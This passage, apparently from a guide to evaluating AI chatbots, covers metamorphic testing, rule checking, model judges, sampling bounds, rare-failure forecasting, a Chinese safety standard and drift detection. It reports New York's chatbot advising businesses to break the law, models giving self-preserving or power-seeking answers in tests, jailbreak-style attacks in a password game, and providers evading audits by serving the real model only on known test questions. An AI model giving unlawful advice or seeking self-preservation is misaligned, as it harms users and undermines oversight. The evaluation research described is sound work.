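|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes, no regulation requires businesses to take it | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
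| Are there rules on telling staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes |
| Can a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No, the Federal Trade Commission has outlawed this |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Are there limits on residential rents? | No | Yes, for the city's many rent-stabilised flats |

The chatbot made similar mistakes in other languages. Its answers also varied. One reporter got the correct answer about vouchers, but ten colleagues who asked the same question all got the wrong one.

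The Associated Press tried further questions the following week. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that the chatbot answered that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. The chatbot also answered that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, and recommended assessing the damage and informing the customers.

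Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online, arguing that new technology improves as users find its faults. The city added a warning not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice. Reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024). Over the next two years the city corrected some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

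Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, inherited a $12 billion budget gap and identified the chatbot as a possible saving. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had read the journalists' reports and suggested the cut. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken the chatbot down. That October, Sundaram reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026) that the city wanted to forbid companies' automated customer service from giving incorrect information, among other things. Enforcing such a rule will also require an oracle to decide which answers are incorrect.

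The journalists showed that the chatbot gave seriously wrong answers to ordinary questions within its purpose, but they did not measure how often it was wrong. They chose questions on which a mistake would matter, not a random sample of what business owners asked, and they published failures rather than a count of passes and fails. A city spokesperson replied that the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers. That could be true without contradicting The Markup's findings, though the city offered no count either. Whether a few bad answers are acceptable depends on the standard. The chatbot failed by the standard of Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, who had said shortly before the report that government could not risk losing people's trust "even one time". The reporters also could not tell whether anyone had acted on the false answers, or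 why the chatbot gave them when its stated source was the city's own web pages.

Once the questions were published and Adams had passed the story to the team responsible, a correct answer about cash might mean that the chatbot had improved in general or only that someone had fixed that reply. A later tester would need new questions to tell which.

Some of the questions could also be challenged as out of scope. Brick Underground, a New York property site, noted that the city intended the chatbot only for business questions. A landlord letting flats is running a business, so the voucher question seems fair. A tenant's question about withholding rent fits the announced purpose less clearly. Even then, a tester could mark a false answer as a deviation, because the chatbot should have declined the question.

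Writing a reference answer takes more care than the table suggests. For the question about cash, "No, you must accept it" is too simple. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments*, a shop may refuse cash if it has a machine that converts cash to a prepaid card, and it may refuse cash for telephone, mail or internet orders unless the sale takes place in the store. A tester who demanded an exact match would fail a reply that mentioned these exceptions, although it would be better than the reference. It is safer to write down what a reply must include, what it may include and what would make it fail:

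- It must state that shops and restaurants have to accept cash for sales in person.
- It may mention the card machine and remote orders.
- It fails if it denies that any such rule exists, or presents an exception as the general rule.

The reference also needs a date. The City of New York notes in its guidance on app-based sales that earlier interpretations may have exempted some of these sales from the cash rule, and that the department has now rejected those interpretations. A correct reply could therefore have become wrong without any change in the chatbot.

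### Relations between answers

Reference answers are expensive, because somebody has to know the answer to every question. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, avoids much of that work. A tester who cannot say how many pages a search engine should find for "software" can still expect it to find more than for "software testing", since the second search is narrower. Racharak and colleagues give this example and put the idea formally. Let *P* be the system, *x* an input, *f* a change to the input and *g* the change that should follow in the output. The system passes if

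*P*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*P*(*x*)).

Nobody has to know whether *P*(*x*) itself is correct.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues brought this approach to language software with CheckList (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2020). The tester draws a grid in which each row is an ability the system needs, such as handling negation, typing errors or people's names, and each column is one of three types of test.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple questions with known answers, all aimed at one ability. It is modelled on the unit tests that programmers write for small pieces of code. Testers can produce many questions by filling the gaps in a template. In an invariance test, the tester changes something in the input that should make no difference and expects the same output. In a directional test, the tester makes a change that should move the output in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one.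 These last two types come from metamorphic testing.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rate text as positive, negative or neutral. They used messages about airlines because the companies advertised their services for social media. The table gives the percentage of cases each service failed.

| Type | Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
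| Minimum functionality | Plain praise or complaint, such as "I despised that aircraft." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 |
| Minimum functionality | Bad expectation denied at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Invariance | Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| Invariance | Replace one place name with another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Directional | Add an insult, after which the rating should not become more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |

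The services could handle simple complaints but almost always failed on sentences in which a complaint was made and then taken back. A single accuracy score would not show this. BERT, a research model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested alongside the services, scored 92.7% on a standard collection of labelled sentences but failed 84.8% of the cases in the table's second row. In a separate study, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many faults as people without it.

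These services date from 2019 and only sorted text into categories, so the figures say little about today's chatbots. The three types of test carry over. For the pharmacy they might look like this:

- **Minimum functionality.** The template "How many {medicine} can I take {when}?", filled with ten medicines and six phrases such as "at once" or "before bed", gives 60 questions. Every reply should decline to state a dose and should mention the pharmacist.
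- **Invariance.** "Do you have children's cough syrup?" and "Do you have childrens cuogh syrup?" should get the same answer about stock, though not necessarily in the same words.
- **Directional.** "What do you have for hay fever?" should bring up at least as many products as "What do you have for hay fever under £5?"

Chatbots draw their words at random, so the answer in an invariance test may change even if the misspelling has no effect. New York's chatbot gave both possible answers to the voucher question when the wording was identical. The tester should therefore also ask the original question several times to see how often the answer changes, and count a fault only if the misspelling makes changes more common.

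Consistent answers can also be wrong. The chatbot gave the same false answer to all ten Markup staff members who questioned it, so it would have passed an invariance test that varied who was asking.

The tester can get the relation wrong, too. Racharak and colleagues adapted CheckList for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and report various faults in how the models handle language. Under one of their rules, adding a negation should reverse the answer. In their example, they change "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to ask whether this would be "not uncommon". But "not uncommon" means fairly common, so the right answer to both questions is no, and a model that answered both correctly would fail the rule as written. In another example, they change "tired" to "tried" and expect a model to treat this as a harmless typing error, though "tried" is a different English word.

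### Why changing one feature supports a causal conclusion

Suppose the pharmacy's chat records show that the chatbot often reports cheap generic medicines as sold out. The chatbot may be steering customers towards expensive brands, or generics may sell out faster. The pharmacy cannot tell which from the records alone, because the type of medicine is correlated with whether it is in stock.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, demonstrated the same difficulty in a small experiment at the AI company DeepMind. A simulated agent walks up a T-shaped maze and turns left or right to find a reward. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the ordinary maze each type of floor always goes with a reward on the same side. The researchers trained agent A only on ordinary mazes and agent B on every combination of floor and reward side. In the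 ordinary maze, both agents turned left with a probability of 0.996 when the reward was on the left, so an observer would have thought them equally good at finding rewards.

The researchers then set the position of the reward independently of the floor. In the notation of causal analysis, they compared

*P*(left | reward on left) with *P*(left | do(reward on left)),

where "do" means that the experimenter put the reward there instead of waiting for it to turn up there. For B the second figure was still 0.996. For A it fell to 0.536, little better than a coin toss. When they set the floor instead, A followed the floor almost every time, and B turned either way about equally often. Agent A had learned to read the floor.

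The pharmacy can run the same kind of experiment with words. On a day when both products are on the shelf and in the database, a tester asks "Do you have your own-brand ibuprofen?" in one set of new conversations and asks the same question about an expensive brand in another. If "sold out" comes back far more often for the own brand, the change of product caused the difference, because everything else stayed the same. The hypothetical aspirin trial needed two groups of patients, but a chatbot tester can put both versions of a question to the same program, as long as nobody updates it in between and each question starts a new conversation. The remaining source of chance is the program's random choice of words, which averages out over enough repetitions.

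The conclusion covers only the change the tester made. Replacing "own-brand" with a brand name also changes the length of the question and how common its words are, so a careful tester would try several pairs of products. The experiment does not show how the program produces the difference, or whether anyone intended it. The tester also has to think of a feature before testing it. Déletang and colleagues warn that it can be much harder to find out what an agent relies on than to discover that it does not rely on the right thing.

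### Formal rules for a whole conversation

Comparing single replies misses violations of rules about order, such as shipping a product before payment. Alamdari and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, in which □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", ○ means "at the next step", and *a* U *b* means that *b* eventually happens and *a* holds until then. → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

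The pharmacy might want the following rule:

□(dose → (¬recommend U refer))

Whenever a customer asks about a dose, the chatbot must at some point refer them to the pharmacist, and it must not recommend a product until it has done so. One step is a customer's message and the chatbot's reply.

Suppose a customer first asks when the shop closes. Nothing in the rule applies, so it carries over unchanged. Next the customer asks how many ibuprofen are safe, and the chatbot replies that it can't help with that. "Dose" is now true, while "refer" and "recommend" are false. The program rewrites the rule as what remains to be done, (¬recommend U refer), and keeps the original rule for any later dose questions. In the third message the customer asks what is good for back pain, and the chatbot suggests its extra-strength tablets. This makes "recommend" true before any referral, so the program reports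 a violation. A tester who marked each reply separately would probably have passed all three, because each looks harmless by itself.

If the customer had left after the second message, the verdict would have been "not violated or satisfied yet", because a referral could still have followed. The tester must decide how to count such conversations. The rule would also pass a reply that both stated a dose and mentioned the pharmacist, so the pharmacy would need a second rule, □¬states_dose, to catch such a reply.

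Alamdari and colleagues call their program TRAC. A labeller, which can be a language model, marks which of the basic statements are true at each step, and TRAC then uses the logic to check those labels against the rules. They proved that if the labels are perfect, TRAC never reports a violation that some continuation of the conversation could still fix. The program also keeps the steps that led to its verdict, so a reader can see where a rule was broken.

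TRAC was compared with language models that read an entire log, with the rules in plain English, and looked for violations unaided. The logs came from AI agents carrying out three simulated tasks: planning truck deliveries, cooking a meal in a text game and using a thermometer in a science lesson. TRAC had the highest F1 score on all three. This score is high only if a method finds most of the violations and most of those it reports are real. Even with a small model as labeller, TRAC beat the largest models working alone. Giving those models perfect labels did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they could recognise the events but did not keep track of their order.

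The comparison somewhat favours TRAC. The correct verdicts came from TRAC, working with perfect labels, so a model that read an English rule differently would lose marks. A second experiment gives independent support. Alamdari and colleagues generated lists of unrelated observations, such as a red oval beside a deer, and asked models whether one given event ever followed another. Smaller models began to make mistakes when about ten steps separated the two events, and eventually did little better than guessing. The leading models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps under this simple rule, but declined in the same way under a rule with many branches. They also made more mistakes as the number of complicated rules rose from one to twenty. Rewording the rules or adding the formula did not reliably help.

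A pharmacy's conversations are short and it has few rules, so a good model might be able to judge them without the logic. Labelling errors are a larger worry. If a labeller gets 98% of steps right and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label in a 20-step conversation is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Many of those errors would not affect the verdict, but one missed "refer" could make a compliant conversation look like a violation.

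### Human and model judges

The most flexible oracle is a reader who knows the system's purpose and judges each answer individually. The reader must also know the subject. New York's chatbot page invited users to rate its answers from one to five stars, but a restaurant owner who had never heard of the cash law could give five stars to a confident statement that no such law existed. Rosalind Black could spot the housing errors because she worked on tenants' rights.

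Experts can also disagree about what counts as a deviation. One pharmacist may regard "the packet says two tablets" as dose advice, and another as reading out a label. If both mark the same hundred replies separately, their disagreements show where the written purpose is unclear. The pharmacy can then settle those points in a marking guide before anyone marks the rest. If the two still disagree where the guide is clear, at least one of them has made a mistake.

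People take a long time to read thousands of replies, so testers increasingly use a language model to label them. Alamdari and colleagues measured how accurately six models did this kind of labelling, from a small open one to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the science and cooking tasks, accuracy was between 98% and 99%, except for the smallest model, which scored 87% at cooking. In the truck task, all six scored between 77% and 79%. Model size made almost no difference there, and accuracy on one kind of log is a poor guide to accuracy on another. Newer models may do better, but conversations with customers are messier than simulated game logs.

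A model judge may also have the same fault it is meant to find. If it has learned nothing about New York's cash law, it will accept the chatbot's false answer. Giving the judge the reference answer removes this risk, because it then only has to compare two texts.

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a measured rate when deviations are rare. Suppose the chatbot gives dose advice in 1% of its replies, and the judge catches 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 5% of the good replies. Out of 2,000 replies, 20 are real deviations, and the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags 99 of the 1,980 good replies. Only 15% of the 117 flags are correct, but the pharmacy counts them all and concludes that 5.85% of replies are deviations, almost six times the true rate.

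This judge classifies 95% of all replies correctly, but a judge that passed every reply without reading it would be correct on 99%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a judge for rare faults, and the pharmacy should ask for the two error rates separately.

If *p* is the true rate of deviations, *s* the share of them that the judge catches and *e* the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

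*m* = *sp* + *e*(1 − *p*).

Rearranging gives *p* = (*m* − *e*)/(*s* − *e*), which recovers the true 1% from the example. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in *e*. If the pharmacy believed that the judge's false-alarm rate was 4%, it would calculate a true rate of about 2.2%. If it believed 6%, the result would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. False alarms can also hide a change. If an update doubled the real rate from 1% to 2%, the measured rate would rise only from 5.85% to 6.7%, and the pharmacy might attribute the rise to chance.

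Having someone reread the flagged replies is easier than building a perfect judge. A pharmacist who checks the 117 flagged replies will throw out the 99 false alarms and find the 18 real deviations, with far less work than reading all 2,000. The two deviations the judge missed are among the 1,883 replies it passed, and a pharmacist who rereads 100 of those at random has about a 90% chance of finding neither. To estimate how many deviations the judge misses, the pharmacy can instead write 50 replies that give dose advice, mix them in with the rest and count how many the judge flags. Some of the 50 should be borderline cases like the one about the packet, because the test will overstate the share of deviations the judge catches if the invented ones are easier to recognise than real ones.

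## What a sample of answers can show, and for how long

Marking shows how the pharmacy's chatbot answered the test questions, but the pharmacy needs to know how it will answer the questions customers ask next month. It has to work from a sample because nobody can try every possible question. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10³⁰ strings of ten words, and even if only one in a billion billion makes sense, a trillion questions remain. Replies also depend on the earlier conversation and on chance, so even asking every question once would not show for certain how the chatbot will answer next time.

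### What a run of good answers rules out

Suppose the tester picks questions at random from those that customers ask, and let ε be the probability that such a question gets a deviating reply. A single question fails to reveal the problem with probability 1 − ε. If the questions are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, *m* of them all fail to reveal it with probability

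(1 − ε)ᵐ.

To see the deviation at least once with probability 1 − η, the tester must bring this figure down to η. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − ε) is very close to −ε when ε is small, gives

*m* ≈ ln(1/η)/ε.

For a 95% chance, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/ε questions. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the same formula and adds that the first deviation appears after 1/ε questions on average.

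| True rate of deviations | Chance that 1,000 questions all miss it | Questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | less than 0.01% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 3 million |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the true deviation rate when a test finds no deviations. If 1,000 questions produce none, setting (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives ε ≈ 0.003, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run of 1,000 would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/*m* after *m* clean answers. A single deviation in 1,000 raises the bound to about 0.47%, and two raise it to 0.63%. If the judge catches only 90% of deviations, the bound for a clean run rises from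 0.30% to 0.33%.

The pharmacy's chatbot answers 200 questions a day, or 73,000 a year. A test of 1,000 answers that finds no deviations is compatible with anything from zero to about 220 deviations a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of deviation. The pharmacy could tolerate 220 wrong answers a year about closing times, but perhaps not a dangerous dose in 1 of every 10,000 answers, which would affect about seven customers a year.

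The pharmacy can avoid asking 30,000 questions if it knows which kinds of question can lead the chatbot to give dose advice. Suppose 2% of customers' questions concern doses, and the chatbot gives dose advice only in reply to those. A rate of 1 in 10,000 over all questions is then 1 in 200 among dose questions, and 600 dose questions give the same 95% chance of detection. This smaller test is enough only if the second assumption holds, because it would miss dose advice given in reply to other questions, such as those about back pain.

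### Questions that are too much alike

Testers often produce questions by filling templates, and 1,000 questions made from 50 templates are not 1,000 independent draws. If the chatbot treats every version of a template alike, the tester has in effect asked 50 questions, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures is about 6% instead of 0.3%. The correct bound usually lies between the two. As a rough guide, if each template has *k* versions and the outcomes within a template have correlation ρ, a sample of *m* questions is equivalent to *m*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 345, and the bound is about 0.9%.

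The correlation is hard to guess, because models can respond very differently to questions that mean the same thing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without tricks to get round refusals. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version, and found that rewording often changed it by several orders of magnitude. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had an estimated probability of zero when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and 14% when asked for ways to "degrade" someone on that basis. Rewording is therefore useful, but a cautious tester will count templates rather than questions when calculating the bound.

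Repeating a question word for word can also reveal harmful answers that a single try misses. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it instead drew words at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate on single answers but reached only 64% with repetition. Olmo-3-7B, the model least prone to harmful answers, went from 0.3% to 18%.

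Some of that rise may come from errors by the model that judged the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, then by the detection formula 63% of requests will collect at least one false flag in 10,000 tries. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge could err. But their main point holds, because one refusal is weak evidence that the same request will be refused the next time. A tester who wants the overall rate of deviations should use a fixed number of queries to ask many different questions once each. Asking ten questions 100 times each gives precise figures for those ten but almost no information about the rest.

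### Questions unlike those of real users

The formula gives the rate for the test distribution. The rate in use may be quite different if real customers ask other questions, or ask the same ones in other proportions. For example, staff might write all 1,000 test questions in tidy English, while many customers write in Polish.

Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose test drives almost never include snow, sold to someone who lives where it snows constantly. Let ε now be the share of snowy drives in the test, δ their share in use, and *L* the amount by which snow might raise the failure rate. Srivastava proves that if the tester draws *m* drives at random from the test distribution, every method of estimating the failure rate in use has, in the worst case, an average error of at least

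(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose one test drive in 10,000 is snowy, the tester makes 1,000 drives, half of the owner's drives are in snow, and the car might fail on all snowy drives or on none. The error is then at least 11 percentage points, because in about 90% of such tests it never snows. In those tests, a car that is safe in snow produces the same results as one that is not, so no analysis can tell them apart. If the test never contains the relevant condition (ε = 0), the number of drives makes no difference.

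The best remedy is to draw the test questions from records of real conversations. A pharmacy that has run its chatbot for a month has about 6,000 questions to choose from. Before launch, it can only write questions like those its customers would ask, perhaps starting from ones asked at the counter. The pharmacy must also keep drawing new samples, because customers' questions change over the year, for example from hay fever in May to flu in November.

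A targeted search, like the journalists' test of New York's chatbot, may find a failure in an afternoon that random sampling would miss for years, but it cannot show how often the system fails.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A pharmacy could just about manage to ask 30,000 questions, but the developer of a popular model cannot get the same assurance by testing. People put billions of questions to the model, so a deviation that occurs once in a million answers would still occur thousands of times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, proposes forecasting such failures from test questions that came close to producing one. Even a question that the model refuses to answer has some probability, perhaps tiny, of getting a harmful answer. This probability varies from question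 to question, and the riskiest questions in a small test give a rough idea of how risky the riskiest will be among a much larger number.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the riskiest has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of eliciting the bad behaviour and the tenth riskiest 10⁻⁶. Then roughly one question in 100 reaches 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as the questions become ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for the riskiest question in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000. An exponent of 1.8 means a probability of about 1 in 60, far higher than for any question in the test.

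In practice Jones and colleagues give each question a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is its probability of eliciting the behaviour. Writing *S*(ψ) for the share of questions that score above ψ, they fit the straight line

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

to the ten highest scores and extend it. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It predicts a line of this kind for many distributions, though not for all.

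They tried the method on requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two versions of Claude and the base models from which Anthropic had developed them. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases across all their combinations of test size and deployment size. The method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were also fairly accurate for a different kind of behaviour, choosing power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under various standing instructions.

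Jones and colleagues acknowledge important limits to these results. They never forecast for a deployment more than 1,000 times the size of the test, and they drew the test and deployment questions from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users behave differently. Most of their experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could read off from the model's own calculations, although the same instructions can be worded in many other ways.

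A later test was less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tried, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

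They trace the errors to three sources. The forecast rests on only ten points, and chance variation in them tends to make it slightly too high. The true relation may be curved, not straight, which can push the forecast either way. The most serious source is that the test may lack a rare kind of question that real use contains. They demonstrated this with a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so by the detection formula a test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none. The line then describes only ordinary prompts, and the forecast is far too low once an attack turns up. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until its risks follow the line, which requires access to the weights. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60.

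Angell and colleagues had more success predicting the worst risk among questions they had set aside. But they divided their reworded requests at random, so nearly every "unseen" question was a new wording of one they had already measured. Their way of estimating small probabilities also needs access to the model's weights.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour from a model's replies alone. The behaviour must be measurable by degree, as excessive reply length is. The tester sends a batch of prompts, keeps those that produced the longest replies, generates variations on them, and repeats the process. If each round keeps the top tenth, and after two rounds 30% of the prompts produce replies over the length limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Eshra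 and colleagues tried the method on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, and could obtain estimates from as few as 200 replies. But a mathematical procedure assembles the prompts from word fragments, and the estimates varied a great deal with the procedure used. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use. The estimates are more useful for comparing two models on the same prompts.

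None of this helps the pharmacy much, because without access to the model's probabilities it would have to estimate each one by repeating the question. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 replies per question for this, which comes to at least 100,000 replies for 1,000 questions. Asking 30,000 different questions once each would take fewer replies and would not depend on the assumption that a straight-line trend continues.

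### A national pass mark

China has written sampling of this kind into a national standard. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, GB/T 45654-2025) sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk: eight violations of "socialist core values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two kinds of inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medical information. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31. The rule applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a provider cannot meet the threshold by adding a filter.

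An appendix describes how to check this. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others, and updates it at least monthly. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and mark the answers by hand. They also draw at least 1,000 and mark the answers with tools such as keyword lists and classification models. At least 90% of the answers in each sample must pass.

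If the bank is large, the two samples are separate and the marking is accurate, the chance of passing depends on the true share of acceptable answers as follows.

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one sample of 1,000 | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | less than 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

A service with a true rate of exactly 90% meets the requirement but fails the double check almost three times in four, while a service at 89% passes about once in 35 attempts. To be confident of passing, a provider needs a true rate of about 92%. With the smallest permitted bank, a sample of 1,000 would include half of the questions, and chance would matter less. Samples of 1,000 are therefore large enough to separate good services from clearly bad ones at a threshold of 90%.

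The overall percentage can still hide a complete failure on one subject. Imagine a bank of 2,000 questions with 50 each on discrimination by age, gender and health. A service that gave a discriminatory answer to all 150 and a good answer to everything else would score 92.5% on average, and would almost certainly pass. The questions in the bank are about risky subjects and most customers ask about other things, so this score does not mean that 7.5% of customers will get an unacceptable answer.

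The standard also tests refusals. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from a bank that the model should refuse and at least 300 from a bank that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. The pairing is sensible, because a model could pass either half alone by refusing everything or nothing. The samples are small, though. With 300 questions, a model that refuses only 93% of those it should refuse still has about a 10% chance of passing that half.

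The meaning of a pass depends on what the assessors count as a fault. The first group of risks includes inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity. The subjects on which a model should answer questions include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". An accurate answer that embarrassed the government could count against a service. A pass therefore shows that a service conforms to the purposes of the Chinese authorities, not that it is generally safe or truthful. Other countries share some of those purposes, such as avoiding discrimination and protecting privacy.

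### Noticing that a system has changed

The standard expects providers to repeat their safety assessment after important updates. Customers who never hear of an update, like the pharmacy in April, have to detect it themselves.

Such changes became a public controversy in July 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They had asked the March and June versions of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, the same questions. The March version correctly answered whether certain numbers were prime 97.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the June version. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that the model was getting worse.

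Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected to both measures. Every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always that it was not, so neither could do the task, and a test made only of non-primes would have shown a large improvement. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added non-primes, and on the expanded test accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its programs, which the automatic check counted as errors without testing whether the code inside worked. The critics accepted that the behaviour had changed, and the change would have caused a real problem for a customer whose software expected bare code, but the study was much weaker evidence of lost ability.

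The pharmacy could watch for change by comparing pass rates, but this takes many replies when deviations are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deviations from 1% to 2%, it would need about 2,300 replies from each period. Comparing the full wording of the replies is far more sensitive. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to do this that needs only the text.

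The tester collects several replies to each of, say, 25 prompts in March, and does the same in April with identical settings. For any two replies to the same prompt, let *k* be the number of positions at which both have the same character. The tester then calculates

*D* = (average *k* between two March replies) + (average *k* between two April replies) − 2 × (average *k* between a March and an April reply).

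If nothing has changed, March replies resemble April replies as much as they resemble other March replies, and *D* is close to zero. If two replies from the same month agree at 12 positions on average, and two from different months at 9, then *D* = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To test whether chance could produce a 6, the tester splits all the replies at random into two groups and recalculates *D*, perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of 1,000 splits give 6 or more, the *p*-value is 0.01, and chance is a poor explanation.

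Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They had compressed some by storing the weights less precisely, which makes a model cheaper to run, and had given others a hidden statistical pattern that marks their text as machine-made. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and an average of ten replies to each prompt, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting such a change. It could also usually detect a little extra training, even when the training was on computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

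They then examined commercial services in the summer of 2024. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, and nine companies sold access to them, so Gao and colleagues could compare each company's replies with those of the original. Eleven of the 31 endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) gave replies that differed from what Meta's weights produce. Each check cost less than a dollar. All four models served by Perplexity failed, and one was about as far from the original as a different company's model would have been. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any technique that could alter the replies. One of them, Together AI, passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

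Answers can differ in wording without being worse. On programming tasks, the statistical distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy, so the test is best used to flag differences for closer inspection.

### When the provider may be hiding the change

Gao and colleagues did not assume that a provider would try to escape detection. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) considered providers who bill for an expensive model but secretly use a cheaper one. They trained programs to tell a compressed model's replies from the original's, but these did no better than chance. Asking the model what it is didn't work either. It might name its developer, but it rarely gave its size correctly, and a standing instruction could usually make it claim another identity. Cai and colleagues also got much poorer results than Gao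 and colleagues when they used the same test. On smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time.

A dishonest provider can make detection harder. It can send only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model, so that most replies are genuine. It can also recognise well-known test questions and reserve the real model for those, so testers have good reason to write new questions. Cai and colleagues found stronger evidence in the probabilities that some services report with each word, but not every provider reports them, and those that do can stop. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes another test for substitution and applies it, alongside older tests, to three commercial services.

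Substitution does seem to happen, at least among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 services, used in 187 academic papers, that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the replies come from. They examined three popular ones closely. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed an identity check that compares replies to specially chosen questions with known models' replies. Three more differed substantially from the official service. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

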